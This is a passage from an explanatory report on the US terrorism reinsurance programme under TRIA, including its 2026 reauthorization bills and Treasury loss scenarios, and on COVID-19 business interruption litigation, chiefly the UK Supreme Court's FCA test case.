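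The rule helps to explain why a programme that gives away reinsurance appears to save the government money. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the House's 2026 bill to increase spending and revenue by several billion dollars each, and to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The deficit would fall probably because the government would recover more than it had spent after most of the attacks that the office considers. But the estimate is an average over possible events, so it gives little indication of what the worst of them would cost the government.

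### What Congress has changed since 2002

Congress has extended the programme four times. Apart from a change in 2007 that added attacks with no foreign connection, it has mostly used these extensions to move costs from the government to insurers and their customers. The main figures changed as follows:

| | 2002 Act (in 2003) | 2005 extension (by 2007) | 2007 extension | 2015 extension (by 2020) | 2019 extension |
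|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme ends | 2005 | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 | 2027 |
| Attacks covered | Foreign | Foreign | Any | Any | Any |
| Industry trigger | None | $100m | $100m | $200m | $200m |
| Insurer's deductible | 7% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Federal share above it | 90% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Aggregate retention | $10bn | $27.5bn | $27.5bn | $37.5bn, then indexed | Indexed ($58.7bn in 2026) |
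| Mandatory recovery rate | 100% | 100% | 133% | 140% | 140% |

The cap has stayed at $100 billion throughout, so inflation has reduced its real value. The 2015 extension came after the programme had lapsed for 12 days.

Under the 2003 rules, the insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and a $500 million loss would have had a $70 million deductible. The government would have paid $387 million of the loss, and the insurer would have paid $113 million in total. Under the current rules, the insurer would pay $260 million, more than twice as much.

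Growth in premiums has shifted more of the cost to insurers without any new law, because deductibles rise in step with premiums. Based on 2025 premiums, deductibles total about $65 billion, more than the whole insured loss from 11 September 2001 in 2024 dollars. If a similar loss fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, the government would pay nothing. In practice, an attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, and the government would probably pay something to those hit hardest. But with a retention of $58.7 billion, it would then have to recover almost everything it had paid, plus 40%.

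For losses of that size, the Act now works more like an emergency loan than a subsidy. The government quickly pays the insurers that an attack hits hardest, then recovers the money from the customers of all insurers in the programme. The Congressional Research Service warns that if Congress keeps raising the private sector's share of losses, the programme may end up sharing very little risk. The Service mentions charging insurers a premium in advance as an alternative, though that would change the programme's design much more.

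### The bills of 2026

The programme expires on 31 December 2027, but insurers need a decision earlier because a one-year policy that starts after 1 January 2027 will still be running when it ends. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, told the Treasury in May 2026 that insurers would begin excluding terrorism from such policies if Congress had not acted.

On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 7128, which would extend the programme to the end of 2034. The vote was 373 to 15, according to APPA, an association of publicly owned electric utilities. The bill would not change the trigger, the deductibles, the federal share or the cap. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a proposed committee amendment that would have limited the extension to five years and raised the trigger, but the House included neither change.

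The House bill mainly changes certification. It would raise the $5 million floor to $10 million for attacks in 2029 or later, which its sponsor, Mike Flood, described as keeping pace with inflation. It would also require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to review an attack, and to decide on certification within 90 days of the notice. If the Secretary lacked enough information, the review could continue for up to a year after the damage occurred. A certification would be irrevocable, and the Treasury would have to explain to Congress why it had not certified an attack it had reviewed.

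These deadlines would give insurers limited certainty, because the text in the Congressional Record does not require the Secretary to start a Treasury review. That text counts the 30 days for the notice from the start of the review, although the Casualty Actuarial Society describes the notice as due within 30 days of the attack. Once a review began, a missed deadline would hurt insurers, because the Secretary could no longer certify the attack, whereas a late decision can currently still bring them federal money.

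As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would also extend the programme to the end of 2034, but it would not change certification. Both bills would postpone the deadlines for collecting mandatory surcharges, moving the last from 2029 to 2036. The Senate passed its bill, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the bill still differed from the House's version, so the two chambers would have to compromise or one would have to accept the other's text.

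No version of the bill had become law by 7 December 2026. House leaders had scheduled a vote on the Senate's version for the following day under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes that version without amendment, the bill will go to the President for signature without the House's own certification deadlines.

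## What the American scheme has and has not achieved

Both bills would extend a programme that has never paid a claim. The evidence on it so far is limited to its effect on the insurance market and estimates of what would happen after an attack. In its June 2026 report to Congress, the Federal Insurance Office judged the programme largely effective and concluded that private insurers still could not carry the risk alone.

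### How many firms buy the cover

Treasury analyses found terrorism cover in 27% of commercial policies in 2003, the programme's first full year, and in about 60% by 2006. This rise is the best evidence that the Act revived the market, but it is hard to tell how much of it the Act caused, because insurers were also rebuilding their capital in those years and there was no further attack like that of 2001.

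The early statistics are also rough. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most came from private surveys until Congress told the Treasury in 2015 to collect data from insurers. The newer figures leave out firms' own captive insurers and workers' compensation, where terrorism cover is universal:

| Share with terrorism cover, measured by | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | about 80% | 79% | 76% |
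| Premium | 63% | 58% | 56% |
| Property limits | 75% | 51% | 41% |
| Liability limits | 68% | 59% | 77% |

A limit is the most that a policy will pay. The first row mainly reflects small firms, because they hold most policies, and the rows based on limits mainly reflect large firms. In 2025, three-quarters of policies included some terrorism cover, but the policies without it accounted for 59% of property limits.

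The fall in property cover since 2018 may be smaller than it looks. A committee of insurers that advises the Treasury has suggested that some buyers moved to a different kind of insurer rather than giving up their cover. The liability figure rose 18 points in one year, so a few very large policies, or changes in how insurers report them, may strongly affect these measures. The share measured by premium is steadier, and has fallen seven points in seven years.

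Firms in large cities, the most obvious targets, do not buy more terrorism cover than firms elsewhere. In 2025, 50% of property limits in 26 large metropolitan areas included it, against 52% in the rest of the country. Measured by premium, take-up was 58% in New York State and 70% in Maine. Places of worship are an exception, at 72%, although they pay a larger share of their premium for terrorism cover than other customers do.

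If an attack destroyed a typical group of insured commercial buildings, more than half of the property loss might therefore fall outside the Act. Owners would have no terrorism claim for that part of the loss, so the government would have no insured loss to share. Laws in some states would narrow the gap by requiring standard fire policies to pay for fire damage whatever caused the fire.

### What the cover costs

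Where insurers charged separately for terrorism cover from 2023 to 2025, the charge averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the policy's premium. Policies accounting for another 31% of premiums include the cover at no extra cost. Firms that insurers consider likely targets often buy a standalone terrorism policy instead. In 2025 a standalone policy under the Act cost $554 per $1 million of cover, compared with $27 for terrorism cover inside an ordinary policy.

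Aon, an insurance broker, told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the programme began. Some of that fall might have happened anyway as time passed after the 2001 attacks. Today's prices also depend on free federal reinsurance, so we can't tell from them what the cover would cost without it.

According to the Federal Insurance Office, captives earned $13.1 billion from terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, and other insurers earned $64.1 billion. Insurers have not had to pay for a certified attack out of this money. But the $64.1 billion is not much more than the $59 billion that the attacks of 2001 cost in 2024 dollars, and insurers also had to meet their expenses out of it.

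### Two imaginary attacks

Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much their existing policies would pay, and how much of that total would fall on them, their private reinsurers and the government. Small insurers do not take part.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2025 Data Call* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which 10-ton truck bombs explode on two bridges near Newark, New Jersey, on 11 September 2024. The wreckage blocks the shipping channels and closes the Port of Newark for twelve weeks. Insurers had to count damage around the bridges, injuries to workers, and the insured income of businesses that rely on the port.

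The following year's exercise, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), combined a physical attack with a cyberattack. In the scenario, terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The explosion damages eleven data centres and an electricity substation. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and the rest after a week.

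Insurers reported these losses to the Federal Insurance Office:

| | Newark: insured loss | Newark: government pays | Ashburn: insured loss | Ashburn: government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic insurers | $560m | $0 | $4,228m | $1,099m |
| Foreign insurers | $549m | $6m | $5,630m | $1,502m |
| Captives | $408m | $276m | $4,722m | $2,245m |
| Total | $1,517m | $281m | $14,580m | $4,846m |

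In the Newark case, the large domestic insurers would receive nothing, because none would lose more than its deductible. Captives would receive $275.7 million of their $408 million loss, or 68%, because the deductible is a fifth of an insurer's premiums and most captives collect little in premiums. A captive that charges its owner $5 million a year has a deductible of $1 million, even if it insures a building worth $300 million.

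The captives' trade association replies that its members recover more because they insure more property in dangerous places. Treasury data confirm that captives concentrate on large cities, but the Federal Insurance Office attributes their higher recoveries mainly to their low deductibles.

Surcharges would recover 140% of what the federal government paid, or about $394 million after the Newark attack and $6.8 billion after Ashburn. The Ashburn amount is roughly 2% of one year's eligible premiums. After Newark, a shop in Nebraska that had declined terrorism cover would help repay money that had gone almost entirely to captives.

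According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, federal payments would probably begin at a loss well below the total of all insurers' deductibles. In the Newark case, they begin at a loss of $1.5 billion.

Nearly nine-tenths of the Ashburn loss comes from cyber policies, mainly because businesses across the country lose income while the cloud provider is down. The total is probably too high for a single outage, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever large provider would cost that insurer the most, and different insurers may have picked different providers. On the other hand, the exercise left out legal liability, regulatory fines and small insurers.

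The Treasury also told insurers to assume that the Secretary certified the attack quickly and that exclusions for damage to critical infrastructure did not apply. Neither assumption would be certain to hold in a real cyberattack. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) warned the Treasury that establishing who was responsible could take a long time, which would leave it unclear whether the Act applied.

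### Attacks too large for the cap

Losses from both hypothetical attacks would fall well below the Act's $100 billion cap, but those from a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack could far exceed it. The Federal Insurance Office cites estimates of up to $625 billion from RMS, a catastrophe-modeling company. If policies covered all of that, the cap would limit payments to about 16 cents per dollar of loss.

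Most of the loss would probably not count toward the cap, because many property policies exclude such events whatever the cause, including terrorism. The Office reports that insurers have begun to offer somewhat more cover for these events, although this cover is probably much scarcer in large cities than the national figures suggest. Private reinsurers also sell far less protection against these attacks than against conventional bombs.

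Insurers have a good reason for the exclusion. In 2006 Insurance Journal reported that the largest loss of this kind in the American Academy of Actuaries' models was more than two-thirds larger than the surplus of the whole property and casualty industry. Surplus is the capital insurers have left after setting aside what they owe, so covering such a loss would have bankrupted many of them.

State laws do not allow workers' compensation insurers this option. The only limit on what they pay is the scale of benefits the law sets for injured workers. Workers' compensation brought in $69.2 billion in premiums in 2025, about a quarter of domestic insurers' premiums from eligible policies. If a radiological attack struck an office district, a building's property insurer might owe nothing while the workers' compensation insurer owed medical care and lost wages for all the workers inside.

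An insurer that cannot exclude a peril can still charge for it or turn the customer away. Where insurers charge separately for terrorism in workers' compensation, the charge averages 19% of the premium in the District of Columbia and 0.3% in Vermont. An employer that no insurer wants can buy coverage, usually at a higher price, in the "residual market", where the state makes insurers share such customers. The risk therefore stays with the industry even when an individual insurer avoids it by refusing a customer.

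Compulsory catastrophe cover has lasted for two decades without an obvious retreat by insurers. If the ban on exclusions were driving them away, the residual market should have grown. It did grow after the attacks of 2001, but since 2007 it has stayed between 4% and 6% of premiums. The share of employers insuring themselves rose only slightly, from 23.9% in 2007 to 26.1% in 2022. But insurers had federal reinsurance throughout, and Aon argues that without it they could reduce the risk only by leaving the business.

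### The lapse of 2015 and the Boston bombing

The programme expired on 31 December 2014, and President Obama signed its renewal on 12 January 2015. The gap may not be a clean test of how insurers behave without federal support, because some had prepared for it. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents buyers of insurance, told the Treasury that when earlier renewals ran late, its members received policies with "springing exclusions". These clauses cancel terrorism cover if the Act expires while the policy is running.

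The market did not collapse in those 12 days, but that is weak evidence that it could do without the Act. Most policies were already in force, and insurers had good reason to expect Congress to renew it soon. The Treasury's data start in 2015, so it has no comparable figures from before the lapse. The Federal Insurance Office notes only that the market has fluctuated when the programme lapsed or its renewal was in doubt. The springing exclusions suggest that a longer gap would cause more trouble, since more policies would come up for renewal during it.

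The Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 came closer to testing the Act itself. Two bombs killed three people and injured hundreds, and police closed the surrounding streets for days. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror, but the Treasury never certified it. Property and liability losses appear to have been below the $5 million minimum for certification, and much of the cost was medical treatment, which health insurers cover outside the programme.

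The lack of certification could help or hurt policyholders, depending on the wording of their policies. A firm that had declined terrorism cover might still have a claim if its policy excluded only certified attacks, while one that had paid for cover against certified attacks might have to rely on the rest of its policy. Because the Act set no deadline for a decision, neither firm could know when it would get an answer.

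Some firms pay to avoid this uncertainty. In 2025 they spent $211.5 million on standalone policies that pay whether or not the Treasury certifies an attack, compared with $621.2 million on standalone policies under the Act. At large domestic insurers, policies that do not depend on certification grew from 45% to 66% of standalone premium between 2023 and 2025.

The federal payment process remains untested. The Treasury has never certified an attack, reimbursed an insurer, divided money under the cap or collected a surcharge. Pool Re has paid claims for 13 certified events, all small enough that it did not need a government loan.

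### Criticisms of the Act

The most common criticism is that insurers get valuable reinsurance for free. Defenders answer, correctly, that the government would recover more than it paid out after attacks like the two in the Treasury's exercises. But it would do so through a surcharge on policyholders in general, whatever their risk. Low-risk firms, rather than taxpayers, would then subsidize high-risk ones. After the largest attacks, the law might not require the surcharge.

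A related complaint is that free federal reinsurance crowds out private reinsurance. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004) tracked share prices through 13 events leading up to the Act. Prices mostly fell in the industries the Act was most likely to affect, including banking, construction and property. The researchers suggested that the Act might have impeded better private arrangements. They also suggested that investors might have come to expect less federal aid after a future attack, an explanation that would not support the complaint.

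Private reinsurance has grown alongside the programme. Treasury studies put the capacity for terrorism at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorist loss. Comparing these figures exaggerates the growth, because the 2023 figure adds up what every insurer has bought for its own losses, and no attack would use all of it. Reinsurers say they sell as much as they do because the government limits the worst losses. They may be right, but they benefit from the programme, and nobody can observe what they would sell without it.

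The programme was also supposed to last only three years, and the current bills would extend it to 32. Almost everyone who wrote to the Treasury in 2026 supported another long extension, but most of the 18 responses came from insurers, brokers and their customers. The state insurance regulators' association, which has less to gain, said that without the Act or something similar, private insurers would not reliably provide enough cover (NAIC, 2026).

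The long period without a major attack helps explain why the programme has lasted. Congress hoped that experience would make terrorism easier to price, but insurers learn little from years without attacks about how often a rare catastrophe will happen or how much it will cost. The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that terrorism models had improved in recent years but had not changed fundamentally. If private insurers need reliable probabilities before they take the risk back, they may be no closer to having them than in 2005.

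The last criticism, which the Congressional Budget Office has raised in its studies of the programme, is that subsidised insurance weakens owners' reasons to strengthen a building or put it somewhere safer. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2005) argues that a subsidy could do good by discouraging some spending on protection. Terrorists choose their targets, so barriers around one building may send them to the building next door, which gives each owner a reason to spend more on protection than is best for society. This argument applies to barriers that divert an attack, but not to measures that reduce the damage wherever an attack happens, such as better evacuation plans or backup systems that would keep a business running if its cloud provider failed.

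## The FCA test case and COVID-19 claims in the English courts

No public scheme reinsured British insurers against business losses from disease when the government closed pubs, restaurants and shops in March 2020. Thousands of firms claimed for lost income under their own policies, and their insurers refused to pay.

British business interruption insurance, like the American kind, normally requires physical damage to the insured property. But many policies sold to small and medium-sized firms contained "extensions", which cover some interruptions without damage. One extension, written by the insurer RSA, covered losses from infectious disease, vermin, faulty drains, and murder or suicide at the premises. Firms and insurers disagreed about whether clauses like this applied to a national lockdown.

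The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, took the question to court on behalf of policyholders. It used the Financial Markets Test Case Scheme, which lets a court decide a point of general importance without waiting for a customer to sue an insurer. In June 2020 the FCA and eight insurers agreed to put forward 21 sample policies, with a set of agreed and assumed facts. *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, includes an estimate that the answer could affect some 700 types of policy, more than 60 insurers and 370,000 policyholders.

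A High Court judge and a Court of Appeal judge, sitting together in the High Court, heard the case in July 2020 and gave judgment on 15 September. They found cover in 12 of the 21 policies, according to the FCA, and insurers appealed over 11 of these. The appeals went straight to the Supreme Court, which gave judgment on 15 January 2021, seven months after the FCA issued its claim. The court dismissed all the insurers' appeals and largely allowed the FCA's. The five judges agreed on the result, but Lord Briggs and Lord Hodge had doubts about part of the reasoning.

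The ruling settled what the sample wordings meant. Each firm still had to show that its own policy used similar wording, that it met the policy's conditions, and how much income it had lost.

### What each kind of clause covered

The disputed extensions were of three kinds:

| Kind of clause | What must happen before the insurer pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | A notifiable disease occurs at or near the premises and interrupts the business | RSA: within 25 miles |
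| Prevention of access | A public authority's action prevents access to the premises or their use | Arch: because of an emergency likely to endanger life |
| Hybrid | A notifiable disease leads a public authority to impose restrictions, which stop the firm using its premises | Hiscox: disease anywhere in three wordings, within one mile in a fourth |

A notifiable disease is one that doctors must report to the authorities. The government can add new diseases to the list, and by 6 March 2020 COVID-19 was on it in every part of the United Kingdom. Insurers that covered notifiable diseases had therefore promised to cover a disease that did not exist when they wrote the policies. This was close to silent cover, except that the policies named the category the new disease belonged to.

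The High Court had held that once one person within the radius had caught COVID-19, the disease clauses covered the effects of the disease wherever it occurred. The majority in the UK Supreme Court thought that this reading rewrote the contract. In insurance law, an "occurrence" is something that happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. Each person's illness fits that description, but a disease that spreads across a country does not. RSA's policy also defined a notifiable disease as illness "sustained by any person", and the other items in the same clause, such as vermin and blocked drains, were plainly local. The majority concluded that each illness was a separate occurrence, and that the policy covered only the effects of illnesses within the radius.

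RSA also argued that an exclusion removed the cover altogether. A clause on the last page of its 93-page policy excluded losses from a list of hazards that included pollution, soot, dust and "epidemic and disease". The judges rejected this argument. They held that an ordinary small business would not expect a pollution exclusion at the back of the document to take away the cover for infectious disease granted on page 38.

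One of the two most important questions about the hybrid and prevention-of-access clauses was whether a government instruction had to have the force of law. Hiscox's policies required "restrictions imposed" by a public authority, and the High Court had counted only the regulations of 21 and 26 March 2020. On 20 March, however, the Prime Minister had told pubs and restaurants to close that night. The Supreme Court held that an instruction could count if it was mandatory and clear, and if a reasonable person would understand that they had to obey it without asking about its legal basis. Otherwise a firm that closed at once could have been worse off than one that waited for the regulation. The court did not decide which government announcements passed this test, but it thought the case was stronger for the orders to close named types of business than for general advice to stay at home.

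The courts also had to decide how much of a business had to close before it could claim. The High Court had required a firm to be completely unable to use its premises. The Supreme Court agreed that hindrance was not enough, but held that a firm could claim if it could not use a distinct part of its premises, or could not use the premises for a distinct part of its business. A restaurant that closed its dining room but kept selling takeaways could therefore qualify.

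Hiscox also argued that a restriction had to be aimed at the insured firm or its premises, which would have ruled out the general order to stay at home. The judges disagreed. If police cordon off a murder scene and nobody can reach a nearby shop, the shop cannot trade, even though the police have imposed nothing on the shopkeeper.

### Whether cases inside the circle caused the lockdown

The narrow reading of the disease clauses seemed to hand the case to the insurers. They accepted that firms had lost money and that people near those firms had caught COVID-19. Their argument for paying nothing had four steps:

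1. The policy covers only losses caused by illnesses within 25 miles of the premises.
2. One event causes another only if the second would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test.
3. The government imposed a national lockdown because of the national spread of the disease. It would have done the same if one particular circle had been free of it.
4. The illnesses inside the circle therefore did not cause the firm's loss.

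The UK Supreme Court accepted the third step, that a single healthy district would probably not have changed the government's decision or gained an exemption from it. But it rejected the second step, and therefore the conclusion.

They agreed that the "but for" test gives the right answer in the great majority of cases. Its usual fault is that it counts too many things as causes. If a ship's cargo sinks in a storm, the test counts the decision to build the ship as a cause along with the storm, because the cargo would not have sunk without it. Less often, the test misses real causes. If two separate fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the test implies that neither fire caused the damage, because removing one would still leave the other to destroy the house.

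Each of those fires was enough on its own to destroy the house. No single case of COVID-19 was enough to cause a lockdown, so the judges needed another example, which they adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. In it, 20 people pushed a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. No one person was necessary, because the other 19 would have managed, and no one could have done it alone. The natural answer is that all 20 caused the bus to fall, but the "but for" test gives the absurd result that none of them did.

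The insurers' argument leads to a similarly absurd result when applied to the area each policy covered. A circle with a 25-mile radius covers almost 2,000 square miles, and an FCA map showed that about 20 such circles would cover nearly all of England. Removing the cases in any one circle would probably have made no difference to the lockdown, so on the insurers' argument those cases did not cause it. But nearly every case in England was inside one of the circles, so the same reasoning would rule out almost all of them as causes of the lockdown.

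The bus example established only that an event can be a cause without being necessary or sufficient. Whether it was the kind of cause that obliged an insurer to pay depended on the contract, and here the majority relied on three points:

- Insurers and customers both knew that infectious diseases spread. An outbreak serious enough to close a business would very probably include people on both sides of a line 25 miles away, and the authorities would respond to all of them together. Under the insurers' test, a firm would often lose its cover because the outbreak was serious.
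- English law already had a rule for losses with two causes. If the policy covers one cause and merely fails to cover the other, the insurer pays. If the policy expressly excludes the other cause, the exclusion usually prevails. These policies did not exclude disease outside the circle.
- Courts had already made insurers pay without a "but for" link in disputes over legal costs. When the same lawyers defended an insured company director and an uninsured person, the insurer had to cover costs that the uninsured person's defence would have required anyway.

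The majority therefore held that each case of COVID-19 in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. A firm had to show only that at least one of those cases was inside its circle.

### The argument for weighing the cases

The insurer QBE proposed comparing all the cases inside the circle with all those outside, which was a better argument than the "but for" test. By March 2020 the cases outside any one circle far outnumbered those inside, so on this view the uninsured cases were the real cause of the lockdown. The bus example does not fully rebut this argument, because each of the 20 people supplied a noticeable share of the force, whereas a handful of cases inside one circle contributed almost nothing to the decision to impose a national lockdown.

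The majority replied that the policies set no minimum share of total cases, such as half, 40% or 30%, that the insured cases had to make up. A closed shop's loss was also indivisible, so a court could not order the insurer to pay only part of it, in proportion to the share of cases in the circle.

Weighing would also have produced strange results. Suppose an outbreak leads to local restrictions, with 60 cases inside a circle and 40 outside. If the insurer must pay when most of the cases are inside, the firm has a claim. But if another 80 people fall ill outside the circle, the claim disappears, even though the restrictions, the firm's loss and the number of cases inside the circle have not changed.

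Treating every case as an equal cause gives a rule that is easy to apply, but it has odd results of its own. The insurers imagined a firm on the Isles of Scilly, which they said had no cases until September 2020, and asked whether it could claim for the whole lockdown if a trawler with one infected person aboard sailed within 25 miles. The judges answered that the clause did not extend to somebody who was passing through and could not infect anyone living there. This is sensible, but the policies contained no such condition. Even with that limit, one infected resident would have been enough to make the insurer liable for the full loss.

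### How much income the firm would have earned anyway

The insurers could make the "but for" argument again when the loss was calculated. Almost all the policies contained a trends clause, which adjusts the previous year's results to estimate what the business would have earned without the insured event. If a shop's sales were already rising by 5% a year, for example, the estimate rises too.

Insurers wanted to include the pandemic among the trends. They argued that even if the government had allowed a restaurant to open in April 2020, it would have had few customers because people were staying at home. The UK Supreme Court held that trends clauses exist to measure a loss and should not remove cover that the policy grants elsewhere. Insurers could adjust only for circumstances unconnected with the pandemic. If a restaurant's star chef had been due to leave on 1 April for unrelated reasons,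 the insurer could reduce the claim to account for the chef's departure, but not for the customers who stayed at home because of the pandemic.

The difference between the two courts' approaches could be large. Suppose a pub took £10,000 a week in spring 2019, and fear of the virus cut this to £7,000 in the week before it closed on 20 March 2020. The High Court would have allowed the insurer to assume that sales would have stayed at £7,000, so the pub would have lost £84,000 in sales over 12 weeks of closure. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the insurer must use the full £10,000, which makes the loss £120,000. Both figures are before any deduction for costs the pub saved by closing.

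The rule can also work against a policyholder. A shop cannot claim for the extra sales it would have made as the only one open in town. A clothing retailer whose shop closed but whose website stayed open cannot claim for a fall in online orders, because the shop's closure did not interrupt its online business.

An earlier English decision stood in the way of this result. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged a hotel in New Orleans in 2005 and devastated the city around it. In *Orient-Express Hotels v Generali*, decided in 2010, the High Court upheld an arbitration ruling that the hotel could not recover income it would have lost even if it had been undamaged. An undamaged hotel in an evacuated city would have had hardly any guests. On this reasoning, the more damage a hurricane did to the surrounding area, the less an insurer would owe for a damaged building's lost income.

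The Supreme Court overruled that decision. It held that damage to the hotel and damage to the city were concurrent causes of the same loss, like the two fires, and that both came from the same hurricanes. Lord Leggatt and Lord Hamblen, who wrote the main judgment, had both decided the earlier case the other way, Lord Leggatt as one of the arbitrators and Lord Hamblen as the High Court judge.

They could point to insurers' own practice. After floods in the Cumbrian town of Cockermouth in 2009, insurers paid each shop on the main street as if it had been the only one flooded. Few shoppers would have visited a dry shop on a ruined street, but insurers did not reduce the claims for that reason. The overruling therefore matters well beyond disease, since it removes an argument that would have reduced insurers' payouts most in large floods and storms, when many customers claim at once.

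### Did the court enforce the policies or rewrite them?

The insurers wrote the clauses and tied them to a list of diseases that included plague, cholera and SARS, all of which can spread widely enough to provoke a national response. Lord Briggs thought the insurers' reading would have made cover for such a disease "illusory" just when customers most needed it. None of the seven judges who heard the case in the two courts accepted that outcome.

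The judges also enforced many of the limits on cover, including the 25-mile radius and the caps on time and money, and they refused claims for lost online sales. RSA's disease clause covered no more than three months, and one of MS Amlin's policies paid at most £100,000 for any one loss. Several of the sample clauses gave no cover for the pandemic, and the FCA did not challenge the High Court's decision on them.

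Even so, the majority accepted that the language of the disease clauses was consistent with QBE's weighing approach, and rejected that approach because it made no commercial sense. Lord Briggs found their route "somewhat circuitous" because they refused to treat the whole pandemic as insured once it reached the circle, then arrived at almost the same result through the law of causation. He would have been content with the High Court's more direct reading.

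The judges asked only what a reasonable reader would have understood, because an English court does not interpret a contract by what the insurer privately meant or thought it was charging for. An insurer could still fairly object that a radius already shows which outbreaks it meant to cover, and that it should not also have to exclude all the others. The low limits suggest that insurers regarded these extensions as minor additions, and they may have charged little for them. Low limits protect an insurer from one very large claim, but not from a great many claims at once.

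The court therefore enforced a promise that was probably underpriced. The case for making insurers pay is that they chose the policy wording and could have clearly excluded pandemics, while small firms had no say in the wording. The weakest part of the result is that a firm with a disease extension could recover its full loss up to the policy limit, while a neighbour whose policy required physical damage recovered nothing for the same lockdown.

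### What insurers paid

The FCA collected figures from insurers for two years after the judgment. Claims Mag (2021) reported the first set, and the last appeared in the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023):

| | March 2021 | September 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders with accepted claims | 21,140 | 42,586 | 43,027 |
| Those who had received some money | about 10,200 | 36,066 | 37,978 |
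| Final settlements | £280m | £1,214m | £1,407m |
| Interim payments on open claims | £192m | £297m | £295m |
| Total paid | £472m | £1,511m | £1,702m |

A year after the first lockdown, fewer than half of the firms with accepted claims had received any payment. By March 2023, 88% had, and about 5,000 firms were still waiting. Final settlements averaged about £38,000. The 1,074 firms with open claims had already received an average of £275,000 each, so the unsettled claims included many of the largest.

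About 12% of the 370,000 firms that the case might have affected had claims accepted. The other 88% did not necessarily lose, since some may never have claimed and the FCA left out large commercial contracts and any policy with five or fewer claims. These omissions also mean that the true total is higher than £1.7 billion. The FCA probably overstated the test case's effect when it described £1.5 billion of payments as a direct result of it, since insurers might have paid some of these claims without a ruling.

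Even this incomplete total is more than two and a half times what Pool Re has paid for terrorism in 33 years. Insurers paid it without support from a public fund or a government loan.

### Disputes after the test case

The sample disease clauses in the test case covered an area around the premises. Other policies covered disease only at the premises themselves, and insurers argued that such a clause could not have been meant for a national outbreak. The High Court rejected this argument in *London International Exhibition Centre v RSA* (2023), holding that the same reasoning about causes applied however small the insured area, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024. In practice, policyholders with at-the-premises cover had a harder task, because they had to prove that somebody with COVID-19 had been in their building before the government acted, when few people could get a test.

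Companies with many sites disagreed with their insurers about how many times a limit applied. In *Corbin & King v AXA* (2022), AXA argued that it owed a group of London restaurants no more than £250,000 in total. The High Court held that this limit applied separately to each restaurant and each closure, which raised the possible total to more than £4 million. The pub company Stonegate was less successful later that year against MS Amlin and other insurers. Its policy grouped losses that arose from a single occurrence, and the judge held that one government measure could be a single occurrence for pubs across the country. The number of limits therefore depended on the wording of each policy, even though the losses had the same cause.

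In the Stonegate case the judge also held that the insurer could deduct furlough payments, because they reduced the firm's loss. Under furlough, the government paid most of the wages of staff who had no work. If a closed restaurant lost £50,000 in a month and the government paid £20,000 of its wage bill, the insurer owed £30,000. The Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion in *Bath Racecourse v Liberty Mutual* in February 2025, so as the law then stood, public money meant to protect jobs also reduced what insurers had to pay.

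Insurers then tried to recover part of their payments from reinsurers. Covéa had paid nurseries and other childcare businesses for losses from their closure, and it claimed under a catastrophe reinsurance treaty with UnipolSai. The retention applied to each catastrophe, so Covéa had to show that its customers' losses arose from the same one. UnipolSai argued that a pandemic was not a catastrophe within the meaning of a property reinsurance treaty. The High Court ruled for Covéa in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision later that year. Both courts accepted that the surge of infections in Britain before the closures was a single catastrophe.

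The treaty also counted only losses that occurred within a period of 168 hours. The courts held that a nursery's loss occurred when it had to close, so the months of lost income that followed counted too. Covéa could therefore add its claims together as one catastrophe under its reinsurance and bear its retention only once, even though the same outbreak was thousands of separate occurrences under customers' policies.

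## COVID-19 claims in American courts, and what taxpayers paid

English policyholders won the test case because their policies covered disease without requiring damage. Few American firms had such a clause. American policies usually require "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. According to *Pandemic Risk* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, about 98% of business interruption policies at the end of 2019 had such a requirement, and about 83% also excluded viruses.

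### Whether a closed restaurant is a physical loss

To claim under an "all risks" policy, a firm needs a cause that the policy does not exclude and a kind of loss that it covers. The Supreme Court of North Carolina illustrated these two requirements with an alien spaceship in *N. State Deli, LLC v. Cincinnati Ins. Co* (2024). If the ship crashes into a restaurant, the insurer pays, because the policy does not exclude aliens and the building is damaged. If the ship only dumps glitter on the restaurant, the owner can vacuum it up and probably has no claim. American insurers argued, in effect, that COVID-19 was like the glitter because it did not damage the property.

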